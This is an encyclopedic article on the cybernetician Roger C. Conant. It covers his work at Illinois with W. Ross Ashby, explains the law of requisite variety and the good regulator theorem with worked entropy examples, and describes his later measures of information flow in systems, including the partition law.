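# Roger C. Conant: cybernetician, information theorist and collaborator of W. Ross Ashby

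## Education at Urbana and an academic post in Chicago

Roger C. Conant worked in cybernetics and information theory at the University of Illinois, first in Urbana, where he studied under the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, and later on the Chicago campus. He is known mostly for a nine-page paper he wrote with Ashby. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that the simplest of the optimal regulators of a system acts as a function of that system's states. Later writers call this result the good regulator theorem. Rankless' *Roger C. Conant*, a profile that software compiles from the bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists 911 citations of his work, 567 of them to this paper. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, included the paper in its collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*.

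Far less is on record about his life, and much of it has to come from lists, footnotes and grant numbers.

### Cybernetics and the laboratory in Urbana

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Cyberneticians treat a thermostat, a cow that keeps its blood at a steady temperature and an airport control tower as instances of one problem, in which something disturbs a system and something else acts to keep the result within bounds. The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the name in 1948 for the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine", a phrase Crutchfield quotes in *Requisite Complexity*, his introduction to the 1970 paper for the Santa Fe collection.

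Practitioners never settled on one definition of cybernetics. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, collects several, including "a general theory of regulation" and "the art of constructing defensible metaphors". Conant's work fits the first well and the second hardly at all. Umpleby also traces four lines of descent from the founders. Alan Turing and John von Neumann's cybernetics became computer science, and Wiener's became part of electrical engineering. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch's became "second-order cybernetics", which includes the observer in the system under study, while the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead took theirs into the social sciences. Conant's papers are closest to Wiener's engineering line, which is slightly odd because the laboratory that trained him became the home of second-order cybernetics.

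That laboratory was the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL). Its founder, Heinz von Foerster, had been a technician and radio journalist in Vienna before he came to the United States in 1949. He joined the American cyberneticians that same year as editor of their conference proceedings, and he ran the university's Electron Tube Lab until the BCL opened. According to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000), von Foerster spent a sabbatical learning neurophysiology from McCulloch and physiology from Arturo Rosenblueth, then opened the BCL on 1 January 1958 as an independent division of the Department of Electrical Engineering. Its best-known machine, the Numarete, recognised how many objects were placed in front of it. Photocells fed a network that imitated idealised nerve cells, and all the parts worked at once, so the machine did not count the objects one by one.

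Military money paid for most of this. The Air Force and the Navy had enormous budgets for basic research in the 1950s and 1960s, and Müller notes that the laboratory never supplied a product that either of them used. Cold War rivalry also helped. Umpleby recalls that after the Soviet government began to fund cybernetics generously, hoping to run its planned economy better, people in Washington talked of a "cybernetics gap", a phrase modelled on the "missile gap" of the 1960 election campaign. He judges that the BCL was the country's leading centre for cybernetics during the 1960s.

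Ashby had studied medicine at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London and worked from 1930 to 1959 as a clinical psychiatrist and research pathologist, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*. He pursued cybernetics in his spare time. From 1928 he kept a journal of ideas about how the nervous system organises itself, and in March 1948 he successfully tested the homeostat, an electromechanical device that adapted to disturbances. When he presented his work on homeostasis at one of the Macy conferences, the New York meetings at which American cybernetics took shape, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that it might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) set out the law of requisite variety, by which a regulator can remove no more variety from the outcomes than it has in its own responses.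 The Illinois archivists name Conant and the management theorist Stafford Beer as people whose work the book influenced.

Accounts differ on how Ashby came to Illinois. The University of Illinois Archives date the offer of a post in Biophysics and Electrical Engineering to 1960 and credit von Foerster with instigating it. Umpleby traces the move to an invitation at a 1961 conference at Allerton Park, the university's conference estate. Müller dates the start of the permanent professorship to 1961, which is consistent with both accounts. The sources also differ on when Ashby left the post. Müller gives 1972, the year Ashby died, but the archivists' date of 1970 for his retirement is surely the better one, because a footnote to his paper with Conant, which the journal received in June 1970, already gives his address as University College, Cardiff. Ashby therefore taught in Urbana for about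 nine years, and Conant was there for part of that time.

### Entropy and transmission

Conant took from this setting, above all, a way of measuring uncertainty. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had introduced the measure in 1948, and Ashby used it to study systems of any kind. The university had taken an early interest in information theory. A 1953 volume on its use in biology grew largely out of lectures and discussions that the university's Control Systems Laboratory sponsored in the summer of 1952, according to the volume's introduction, excerpted in Information Philosopher's *Information Theory in Biology*.

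The basic quantity is entropy, written H(X). It measures in bits how uncertain, or how varied, the values of X are:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every value x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of that value. For a fair coin, each side has probability ½ and contributes ½ × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state. The entropy is about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and 0 bits for a coin with two heads.

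Engineers already commonly measured scatter by the root-mean-square, which is roughly the typical size of a deviation. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy because it still works where one can classify the outcomes but cannot measure them, as with the species of fish that a trawler brings up. But entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A room that is at 20 degrees half the time and 21 degrees the other half has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a room that splits its time equally between 20 and 90.

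The second quantity is transmission, which most people now call mutual information. It measures how much two variables share:

T(X:Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose two fair coins always agree. Each has 1 bit on its own, but the pair also has 1 bit because it has only two possible states, both heads or both tails. The transmission is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so seeing one coin tells you how the other landed. If the coins are independent, the pair has four equally likely states and 2 bits, and the transmission is zero. If they agree three times in four, the transmission is about 0.19 bits, which may be lower than one would guess.

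Transmission is symmetrical, so T(X:Y) equals T(Y:X). Two coins may agree because one controls the other or because a third thing controls both, and the value of T alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. But transmission does not require the variables to be numerical or their relation to be linear, which made it attractive to people who wanted one method for brains, machines and organisations.

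### From Urbana to Chicago

Umpleby names Conant among the BCL's graduates, together with Klaus Krippendorff, Alfred Inselberg, Crayton Walker and Umpleby himself. He was writing about his own circle, so there is little reason to doubt him. But the BCL was a division of a department, and in its first decade it had no curriculum and almost no teaching duties; it paid its students out of research projects. Conant's degree must therefore have come from one of the university's ordinary departments, though Umpleby gives neither the department nor the year. Ashby held appointments in both Electrical Engineering and Biophysics, so either is possible. Conant's later address in an engineering department makes Electrical Engineering more likely, but not certain.

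*Information transfer in complex systems, with applications to regulation* (1968), technical report TR-13 from Urbana, is Conant's earliest recorded work. NASA catalogued it as a contractor report, and the entry lists one contract and two grants, all of which appear in Müller's table of the BCL's sponsors. The contract was from the Air Force for "Cybernetics Research". One grant was from the Air Force for work on computational principles in complex systems, and the other was from NASA for a "Study Toward the Mechanization of Cognitive Processes". Von Foerster was principal investigator on all three, jointly with Murray Babcock on the NASA grant. The NASA entry does not name the laboratory, but this funding leaves little doubt that Conant did the work at the BCL.

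Earlier work at BCL had also addressed this theme. From 1963 to 1966 the United States Public Health Service funded a BCL project called "Principles of Information Transfer in Living Systems", with Ashby as co-investigator. Conant's title repeats the phrase "information transfer" and adds regulation, Ashby's lifelong subject.

The 1968 report was probably his doctoral thesis or a version of it. The date fits, as does the length of time between the report and his Chicago post, and the report combines the two topics of his next papers. Müller also observes that BCL authors with a single item on the laboratory's publication list were usually students, and that the item was usually a final thesis, so the laboratory did include theses in the same series as its other publications. None of this is proof, however, and NASA's entry does not describe the report as a thesis.

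By June 1970 Conant had moved to Chicago. His paper with Ashby gives his address as the Department of Information Engineering, University of Illinois, Chicago, so he moved between the 1968 report and that month. He kept his ties with Urbana. His collaboration with Ashby outlasted his student years, and for a time the two men worked on separate campuses more than a hundred miles apart. The 1970 paper also acknowledges an Air Force grant for the "Application of Cognitive Systems Theory to Man-Machine Systems", which Müller lists as another of von Foerster's. The grant may have reached the paper through Ashby alone, who was still at the BCL when it began in October 1969.

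It is not entirely clear what the Chicago department taught. "Information engineering" in that period generally meant the side of electrical engineering that deals with signals, computing and control, as opposed to power and machinery, and a specialist in information transfer and regulation would have fit in well. The name later disappeared. According to UIC's *Robert Sloan steps down as CS department head*, Sloan joined the campus's combined department of electrical engineering and computer science in 1990. Information Engineering could plausibly have become part of that department, and Conant could have moved with it, but neither has been confirmed.

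Other basic facts are missing: his date and place of birth, his degrees and their dates, the ranks he held in Chicago, and the year he retired. They may well be in print, since engineering journals of the time often ran short biographical notes on contributors, and Conant published in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' *Transactions* from 1969. The university's catalogues and its trustees' minutes are the other obvious places to look.

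The fate of the BCL probably explains part of the obscurity. After 1969 a new law, the Mansfield Amendment, limited military research money to projects with direct military applications, and the BCL had none. Von Foerster sought to retire in 1974, and two years later the laboratory had closed for good. Müller passes on a report that ten years after the closure nobody at the University of Illinois remembered it. The University of Illinois Library's guide to the BCL's records, *Natural and Applied Sciences Archives*, lists microfiche of all the laboratory's publications from 1957 to 1976 and personal papers of von Foerster, Babcock, Umpleby and others, but none of Conant's. He does appear in the Urbana archives as one of the former students who, around the end of the 1990s, supplied lecture notes and course materials from Ashby's classes.

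### Other men named Roger Conant

Little is recorded about Conant's life, and he is easily confused with others of the same name. The best-known Roger Conant of the twentieth century was an American herpetologist, a specialist in reptiles and amphibians, who lived from 1909 to 2003. Texas A&M University's library catalogue wrongly gives the herpetologist's dates in its entry for Ashby's *Mechanisms of intelligence* (1981), the anthology that the cybernetician edited, which it lists under "Conant, Roger, 1909-2003". The herpetologist was nearly sixty when Ashby's student wrote the 1968 report. Obituaries also exist for a Roger William Conant and a Roger Royce Conant, but their middle names rule them out.

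Lists of publications need the same caution, and each attribution needs its own evidence. Rankless attributes 23 papers to Roger C. Conant, with co-authors who include Ashby, Paul Heckerling, Thomas Tape, Robert Wigton and Raúl Valdés-Pérez, but software that sorts papers by author name can easily merge two people. Even a paper in the journal *Animal Behaviour* may be the cybernetician's rather than the zoologist's, since the same formulas can measure the information in an animal's signals and in a circuit's.

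Conant may have written *Engineering Circuit Analysis with PSpice and Probe* (1993), a McGraw-Hill companion to introductory courses on electric circuits. It teaches students to simulate linear circuits with the program PSpice, plot the results with its graphing program, Probe, and compare them with theory. The bookseller's description and the library record both give the author as Roger Conant, without a middle initial. The cybernetician taught electrical engineering in Chicago, so he is a much more likely author than the herpetologist of the same name. A title page or preface that gives the author's university would show which of them wrote it.

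## Regulation and information: the papers of 1969 and 1970

Conant's two earliest known journal papers are about regulation. In the first he worked out how regulators depend on information, and in the second he and Ashby proved the good regulator theorem. Both papers build on the law of requisite variety, a limit on regulators that Ashby had published in 1956.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby presented the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D, picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The other player, R, sees the row and picks a column, which stands for the regulator's response. The cell where the row and column meet holds the outcome, and R wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible. Ashby added the condition that no outcome may appear twice in the same column, so if R always gives the same response, different disturbances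 lead to different outcomes.

Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns. To get the same outcome in a second row, R must move to a new column, because no column contains the same outcome twice. With only three columns, each outcome can cover at most three rows, so the nine disturbances must produce at least nine divided by three, or three, outcomes. In bits, this division becomes a subtraction. Eight equally likely disturbances have 3 bits of entropy and four responses have at most 2, so at least 1 bit of variation remains in the outcomes, whatever R does.

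Ashby also proved the law for Shannon's entropy. Write Z for the outcomes. His condition becomes H(R,Z) ≥ H(R,D), which means that for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The entropy of a pair is never more than the sum of the two separate entropies, so H(R) + H(Z) ≥ H(R,Z) ≥ H(R,D). Subtracting H(R) and applying the definition of transmission gives:

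H(Z) ≥ H(D) − T(D:R)

The information transmitted from the disturbances to the regulator cannot exceed H(R), the entropy of the regulator's responses, so a regulator with 2 bits of responses can remove at most 2 bits of variation. It removes that much only if the disturbances determine its responses. A regulator that picks among its four responses at random still has 2 bits of variety, but it transmits no information about the disturbances and removes none of their 3 bits of variation.

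Ashby concluded that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. In one of his exercises, an insect faces ten independent dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second. The dangers amount to at most 10 bits a second and the nerve carries 2,000, so the nerve does not limit the insect.

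Many real systems don't meet the condition about columns, because they absorb some disturbances without any help. Ashby allowed for this by lowering the bound by log₂ k bits when each outcome appears k times in a column. With k = 2, four responses could in principle deal with all eight disturbances and leave no variation in the outcome.

### Reacting to errors and sensing causes

*The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (Conant, 1969) ties regulation to the "transinformation", or transmission, between a regulator and the system that "might be called its opponent". The five-page paper appeared in the *IEEE Transactions on Systems Science and Cybernetics*. It lists Conant's address as the Chicago Circle campus, so he had left Urbana by 1969.

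He distinguished two types of regulator. A cause-controlled regulator gets its information directly from the disturbance, and an error-controlled regulator gets it only from the disturbance's effects. Ashby's example of the second type was the thermostat in a water bath, which cannot respond to someone approaching with a cold flask and acts only when the water starts to cool.

Ashby had already shown in 1956 that error control, in which the regulator gets its information through the outcome, cannot be perfect. If the regulator held the outcome completely constant, the outcome would carry no information about the disturbance, and the regulator would have nothing to act on. He also stated that such a regulator achieves nothing if its response depends only on the outcome and each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance. The outcome then determines the response, and the two together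 determine the disturbance, so the outcomes must be at least as varied as the disturbances.

Conant argued that error-controlled regulators, such as thermostats, work because they are "essentially coding devices" that take advantage of constraints in the sequence of inputs. In other words, they work when one disturbance helps predict the next.

The weather might push a room's temperature up or down by one degree each hour, repeating the previous hour's push nine times in ten. A thermostat could work out each hour's push from the room's temperature and apply the opposite push in the next hour. The room would then be at the right temperature nine-tenths of the time and two degrees off the other tenth of the time. The entropy of its temperature in any one hour would fall from 1 bit to about 0.57.

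No error-controlled rule could bring the information in the room's temperature record below 0.47 bits an hour. Anyone who had the full record and knew the thermostat's rule could work out the weather, so the record must contain all the information in the weather, which is 0.47 bits an hour. If each hour's weather were as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, it would supply one bit an hour and the thermostat would be useless. A regulator with an outdoor sensor could keep the room at exactly the right temperature in either case, provided it could act in time.

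In *Volume 24 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1967) recorded the result that an error-controlled feedback regulator conserves information, calling it "Conant's theorem". In the example, all the information about the weather ends up in the room's temperature, in a different code. Conant and Ashby relied on this result in 1970. They explained that under cause control, information can be lost between the disturbance and the outcome, so the variation can in principle fall to zero.

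Conant and Ashby used a cow to illustrate the difference between error control and regulation that acts before an error occurs. A centre in the cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by generating more heat in the muscles and liver, which is error control. But if ice-cold air is driven past the animal, a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain shows a rise without a fall first. The skin has sensed the cold and the nervous system has acted before any error occurred, so the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve.

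Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", which seems too harsh. A thermostat copes with an open window, a patch of sunlight or a crowd of visitors without distinguishing between them, whereas a cause-controlled regulator needs a sensor for every important cause and has to allow correctly for the effect of each. In 1956 Ashby had described the error-controlled form as having "the greatest importance and widest applicability", and he devoted the rest of his book to it. *Some Comments on Cybernetics and Control* (Kickert, Bertrand and Praagman, 1978) pointed out practical restrictions on applying the theorem to control engineering.

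### Defining regulation and defining a model

In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby asked whether making a model is necessary or optional when designing a regulator. They had a practical worry in mind: someone who begins designing an air traffic system by modelling the flow of aircraft may fear that the model is a waste of time and that another approach would have been better. A proof that models are necessary would remove this fear.

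Conant and Ashby took their framework from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which Ashby had restated in the language of sets. At an airport, for example, the set D contains disturbances such as snow and mechanical emergencies. S contains the events in the system itself, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. R contains the events in the control tower, and Z contains everything that may happen as a result, good or bad. The disturbances affect both S and R, and a fixed mapping, ψ, gives the outcome for each combination of the two. Conant and Ashby called the system that produces S the "reguland".

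One criterion for successful regulation is that every outcome falls within a set of good ones, G. A hunter who hits a pheasant regardless of its angle of flight, the wind and the light is a good regulator in this sense. Another criterion is a small root-mean-square error. Conant and Ashby chose a third, that H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes, be as low as possible. This definition doesn't involve G, so an airport where every flight crashes meets it as well as one where every flight lands, because the outcomes are equally constant.

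Conant and Ashby had more trouble defining a model, because they found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which shrinks all three dimensions by the same factor, about a hundred. A model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, so the factors differ. Mercator's map distorts the land further, and a subway map preserves only the connections. Working models vary just as much. An electric current in a net of conductors can accurately reproduce the flow of groundwater in Arizona, but a model sailing boat does not behave in proportion to a full-sized one.

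The mathematical idea of isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, also has many versions. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns gave a strict one for machines, which matches the states, inputs and outputs of one machine to those of another so that corresponding inputs lead through corresponding states to corresponding outputs. Looser versions treat both machines as black boxes and compare only their inputs and outputs. Just before presenting their theorem, Conant and Ashby conceded that with so many definitions available, one could "make practically any assertion one likes", including their own title, and then adjust the definitions until it was true.

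Conant and Ashby settled on a definition of a model that is close to the black-box one. A regulator counts as a model of the reguland if a fixed mapping, h, turns each state of the reguland into the regulator's response. The regulator need not have parts that correspond to the reguland's parts or imitate how the reguland changes over time.

### The theorem and its proof

The proof starts from the set of states S with a fixed probability for each state, the set of responses R, and the mapping ψ. A regulator is a set of conditional probabilities, p(R|S), which give the chance of each response in each state, so it may respond at random. These probabilities determine how often each outcome occurs, and therefore H(Z). An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as low as possible.

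The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator of a reguland produces events R that are "related to the events S by a mapping", h: S → R. Such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the reguland.

Most of the proof establishes a lemma that in an optimal regulator, all the responses that have any chance of occurring in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state two possible responses lead to different outcomes. One could then shift a little probability to the response whose outcome is likelier overall, or to either response if the outcomes are equally likely. This makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit, but at 0.75 and 0.25 they have only 0.81 bits. So the original regulator was not optimal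 after all.

The last step uses the lemma that all the responses the regulator might give in a particular state lead to the same outcome. One can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the others. H(Z) stays at its minimum, and the regulator becomes a mapping from S to R. Conant and Ashby call this regulator the simplest "in an obvious sense" because all its probabilities are ones and zeroes. They do not consider how many parts it has or what it would cost to build.

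Take a reguland with two equally likely states and a regulator with three responses, which lead to these outcomes:

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | x | x | y |
| State 2 | y | y | x |

A regulator that always chooses a gets x half the time and y half the time, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. A second regulator, which chooses a or c with equal probability in state 1 and always chooses c in state 2, gets x three-quarters of the time, which lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits. The second regulator can still be improved, because a and c lead to different outcomes in state 1, which violates the lemma.

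If the regulator chooses between a and b by coin toss in state 1 and still chooses c in state 2, the outcome is always x and the entropy is 0 bits, so this regulator is optimal. It is not a mapping, because state 1 can lead to either a or b. Dropping b gives the simpler rule 1→a, 2→c, which also keeps the entropy at 0 bits and is a mapping h of the kind in the theorem.

The rule 1→b, 2→c also holds the outcome at x, while 1→c, 2→a and 1→c, 2→b hold it at y. The theorem gives no reason to prefer x to y, even if x is a safe landing. Conant and Ashby knew that different distributions of outcomes can have the same minimal entropy, but they set these ties aside as a complication that would not essentially affect the proof.

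### How far the theorem supports the title

The theorem in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledged in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, but wrote that these are all unnecessarily complex. The regulator that tosses a coin to choose between a and b is one of them. The theorem also does not cover good regulators that fall slightly short of optimal.

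In the abstract, Conant and Ashby make a different claim again, that a regulator which is maximally successful and simple must be "isomorphic" with the system. An isomorphism would give each state a different response, but the mapping h may send several states to the same one. If the example had a fourth response, d, that gave x in both states, "always choose d" would be an optimal rule and a valid mapping, but an observer would learn nothing about the state by watching the regulator. "Isomorphic" would be nearly right under Ashby's 1956 condition that no outcome appears twice in a column, because a regulator that holds the outcome completely constant must then give a different response to every state. The 1970 theorem does not include that condition.

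The two results are therefore less closely related than some cyberneticians have thought. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* reproduces a definition by Klaus Krippendorff, another BCL graduate, who treated the theorem as a stronger version of the law of requisite variety. He held that a regulator needs enough variety and must also be, or have, a homomorphic representation of the system. But neither result contains the other. The law sets a numerical limit for every regulator, good or bad, on a restricted kind of table. The theorem applies to any table but describes only the form of the simplest optimal regulator, without quantifying its performance.

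Conant and Ashby noted that a designer need only search the mappings from S to R, because these always include at least one of the best regulators. Since the proof does not specify where the regulator gets its information, they held that the theorem covers error control as well as cause control. They considered the modelling stronger under cause control, where the regulator and the reguland share the same input. They also relaxed the assumption that the probabilities of the states are constant. If these change slowly, the best mapping changes with them, and the regulator needs a model that varies over time.

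Conant and Ashby's boldest claim was that a successful and efficient brain must model its environment, because it regulates its owner's chances of survival. They considered this no longer open to question and said that it founded a "theoretical neurology". They compared it with the study of the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but hydraulic engineers now knew what a pump ought to do and could measure the heart's efficiency. Students of the brain, they argued, could likewise measure how efficiently it models its environment.

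The proof does not show that any brain is an optimal regulator, let alone the simplest one. According to the abstract, the brain must also form its models "in learning", but the proof does not involve learning. A fixed set of inborn reflexes would satisfy the theorem if it gave the right response in each state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observe that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the theorem does not easily extend beyond its restricted setup. Ashby had drawn large conclusions from short proofs before, as in 1956, when he deduced from the law of requisite variety that Hitler's control over Germany had amounted to exactly one man-power.

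### Who contributed what

The introduction to the 1970 paper credits Conant's 1969 work with suggesting that modelling might be a necessary part of regulation. The section on error control and cause control summarises his results and refers the reader to his full discussion. The set-theoretic definition of regulation comes from a chapter that Ashby published in 1967. Conant is listed first on the paper, although alphabetical order would have put Ashby first, which suggests that Conant did at least half of the work.

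Ashby's journal for 1968 includes a note on "the main features of Conant's thesis", a few pages after the entry on error control. So Conant had written a thesis by then, which makes it more likely that his technical report of the same year was that thesis or a version of it. About a hundred pages later, in an entry on homomorphisms between machines, Ashby noted that for the best regulation "the environment must be a homomorphism of the regulator". He indexed the page under "Homomorphism proved necessary".

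This is recognisably the idea of the 1970 paper, written two years earlier and with the mapping reversed. In the journal, the mapping runs from the regulator to the environment, so the regulator needs at least as many distinct states as the environment has. In the published theorem, it runs from the system to the regulator, so the regulator may be much simpler than the system. Ashby seems to have had doubts almost at once, because he added "But see 6934", a reference to his next entry on optimal regulation and homomorphism.

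Conant's name appears in the notebook index beside the error-control theorem but not beside the entries on homomorphism and regulation. This is weak evidence that the link between homomorphism and regulation was Ashby's idea. Ashby was writing for himself and had no need to give credit, and only a few pages earlier he had been working through Conant's measures of information. Conant may well have suggested the idea in conversation, or corrected its direction afterwards. It is also unclear which of them found the entropy argument in the lemma, though it is close in method to Conant's work of 1969.

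## Measuring how the parts of a system depend on each other: the work from 1972 onwards

The 1970 theorem treats everything under regulation as one variable, S, however many parts it has. From 1972 Conant worked mostly on the parts. He wanted to use a record of how a system's variables behave to find out which of them depend on each other, and how strongly, without knowing beforehand how the parts were connected.

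In a chapter for Klir's *Trends in General Systems Theory* (1972), Ashby explained why classical science's method of taking things apart and studying the pieces one at a time does not always work. It works for ripples on a lake, because each set of rings spreads unaffected by the others. It fails for farm soil, where the statistician R. A. Fisher had argued that plots given only nitrogen and plots given only phosphate could not show what the two would do together.

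A hall light with a switch at each end is a simple example of this. The light is on whenever the two switches are in different positions, and people leave each switch up or down at random. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the light is on, but someone who sees both knows. A study that compared the two switches and the light only in pairs would find no dependence.

### Transmission among many variables

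The psychologist William McGill had extended Shannon's two-variable measure to any number of variables in 1954. Transmission among n variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of all of them together:

T(X1:X2:…:Xn) = H(X1) + H(X2) + … + H(Xn) − H(X1,X2,…,Xn)

This quantity is now usually called "total correlation". It is zero when all the variables are independent. For the hall light, the separate entropies add up to 3 bits, but only four of the eight combinations ever occur, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the transmission is 1 bit, even though no pair of variables shows any dependence.

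Ashby added many identities that relate such quantities to one another, and published tables of them in 1969. Conant drew on both men, so the basic formula was not his, and his contribution was mostly in how he used it. He remarked in 1976 that hardly anyone had used the n-variable theory, and partly blamed unhelpful labels such as "uncertainty analysis". He preferred to call it the analysis of constraint, choosing "constraint" over "dependence" because it does not imply that one variable is acting on another.

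The most useful identity for his purposes concerns groups. Divide the variables into two groups, A and B. Then:

T(all variables) = T(within A) + T(within B) + T(A:B)

The proof takes one line. T(A:B) is H(A) + H(B) minus the joint entropy of all the variables, and the two "within" terms contain −H(A) and −H(B), so H(A) and H(B) cancel in the sum and leave the original definition. The identity extends to any number of groups, and to groups inside groups.

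Take four fair coins, where coin 1 always matches coin 2, coin 3 always matches coin 4, and the two pairs are independent. The separate entropies total 4 bits and the joint entropy is 2, so the transmission is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. Every grouping has to account for those 2 bits, but different groupings put them in different places:

| Grouping | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 2 bits | 0 bits |
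| {1,3} and {2,4} | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| {1} and {2,3,4} | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first grouping matches how the coins really behave, and the second cuts through both pairs.

### Finding the subsystems

Conant's *Detecting Subsystems of a Complex System* (1972), a four-page paper in the *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*, addressed how to find good groupings of a system's variables. A subsystem here is a set of variables that constrain each other strongly and the rest of the system only weakly. Ten years earlier, in an essay Conant later cited, Herbert Simon had argued that many complex systems, from organisms to firms, can be almost completely divided into such subsystems. Ashby expected the future of the field to lie with systems "sufficiently connected to be real systems yet by no means totally connected", a remark Klir quotes with approval.

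An analyst who looks for subsystems by minimizing the transmission between groups of variables must also fix the number of groups, limit their size, or decide how much remaining dependence to tolerate. Otherwise, a single group containing every variable always scores best, with a transmission of zero. The mathematics does not determine this choice, so two analysts with the same data can reasonably find different subsystems.

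The number of possible groupings is also a serious obstacle. Four variables can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Measuring the variables two at a time and then grouping those with strong links takes much less work, since twenty variables have only 190 pairs. Conant's next paper, *Measuring the Strength of Intervariable Relations* (1973), dealt with the strength of such links. Pairwise measurement would group the four coins correctly, but it would miss the link between the hall light and its switches.

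### Hierarchies

*Information Flows in Hierarchical Systems* (1974) appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of General Systems*. According to *Basic Papers on Cybernetics and Systems Science*, an annotated reading list for a 1990 course at the State University of New York at Binghamton, the paper uses Shannon's theory to show that hierarchical structures process information very efficiently.

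A hierarchy can help by spreading work out. Suppose a company receives eight sealed bids, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16, and the director wants the highest. Eight bids carry 32 bits. If four clerks each compare two bids and pass on the higher, and two managers do the same with what the clerks send them, the director sees only two numbers, which carry at most 8 bits. The company still makes seven comparisons in all, as it would without the hierarchy, but nobody has to handle more than two numbers.

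But the saving depends on the question, because a hierarchy is efficient when its lower levels can identify information the top will not need. If the director wanted the median bid, a clerk could not safely discard either of the two numbers, since the median depends on how all the bids are ordered.

### The partition law

*Laws of Information Which Govern Systems* (1976) is Conant's longest paper of the decade and was required reading in the Binghamton course. It treats each variable's changing value as a message to any other part of the system that responds to it. Its central result, the partition law of information, divides all the activity in a system into four kinds.

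Levis (1983), in *Information Processing and Decisionmaking Organizations*, gives the law for a system with an input X, internal variables W1 to W(N−1), and an output Y, which also counts as WN. The total activity, G, is the sum of the separate entropies of the internal variables and the output. The law is:

G = throughput + blockage + coordination + internally generated information

Throughput is T(X:Y), the information that the output shares with the input. Blockage is the information about the input that is in the internal variables but not in the output. Coordination is the n-variable transmission among the internal variables and the output, which measures how much they constrain each other. The last term is the uncertainty that remains in the system's variables once the input is known. Engineers would call it noise, but Levis points out that it is not necessarily undesirable, since a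 system may generate its own information to help it make decisions.

The law follows from the definitions. By McGill's formula, the separate entropies of the system's variables add up to their coordination plus their joint entropy. The joint entropy consists of internally generated information, which the variables do not share with the input, and information they do share with it. The shared information divides into throughput, which appears in the output, and blockage, which does not. The derivation assumes nothing about the system's machinery, so the law holds for a brain or an office as much as for a circuit, and no observation could refute it. Its value depends on whether coordination, internally generated information, throughput and blockage are worth measuring.

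Suppose a clerk receives two reports, each equally likely to read yes or no, copies both into a ledger and announces only whether they agree. The two ledger entries and the announcement each have 1 bit of entropy, so the activity is 3 bits. The announcement carries 1 bit about the reports, which is the throughput. The ledger contains another bit about them that the announcement leaves out, which is the blockage. Any two of the three variables determine the third, as with the hall light, so the coordination is 1 bit. The clerk adds nothing at random, so the internally generated information is zero. If he also tossed a coin and recorded the result, the activity would rise to 4 bits and the internally generated information to 1 bit.

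A person who measured only inputs and outputs would count 1 bit of work by the clerk rather than 3. The difference matters most for a system of limited capacity. Once such a system reaches the limit of its activity, it can raise its throughput only by cutting one of the other three terms. Blockage is perhaps the least obvious of the three, because a system can use capacity on information it then throws away. If an assistant told the clerk only whether the reports agreed, the clerk could repeat that message with 1 bit of activity.

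### Applying the law to people

Kevin Boettcher and Alexander Levis, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the partition law to model military commanders and their staffs. Their paper *Modeling the Interacting Decision Maker with Bounded Rationality* (1981) describes a person who first assesses a situation and then selects a response, choosing among several procedures at each stage. They used G to measure workload. They treated "bounded rationality", Simon's idea that people cannot consider every option, as a limit on the rate of activity. G may not exceed F × τ, where F is the most a person can process per second and τ is the average time between inputs. If the clerk can process 1 bit a second, his pairs of reports must arrive at least three seconds apart on average.

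In this model, a person with unlimited capacity does best to use the same procedures every time, but a person near the limit may have to mix them, presumably because they can use a thorough procedure only if a quicker one sometimes takes its place. Mixing itself requires a lot of coordination. If a person alternates at random between two procedures with five internal variables each, using them equally often, the switching alone adds 10 bits of coordination. This falls to about 4.7 bits if the person uses one of them nine times in ten, and to zero if they always use the same one.

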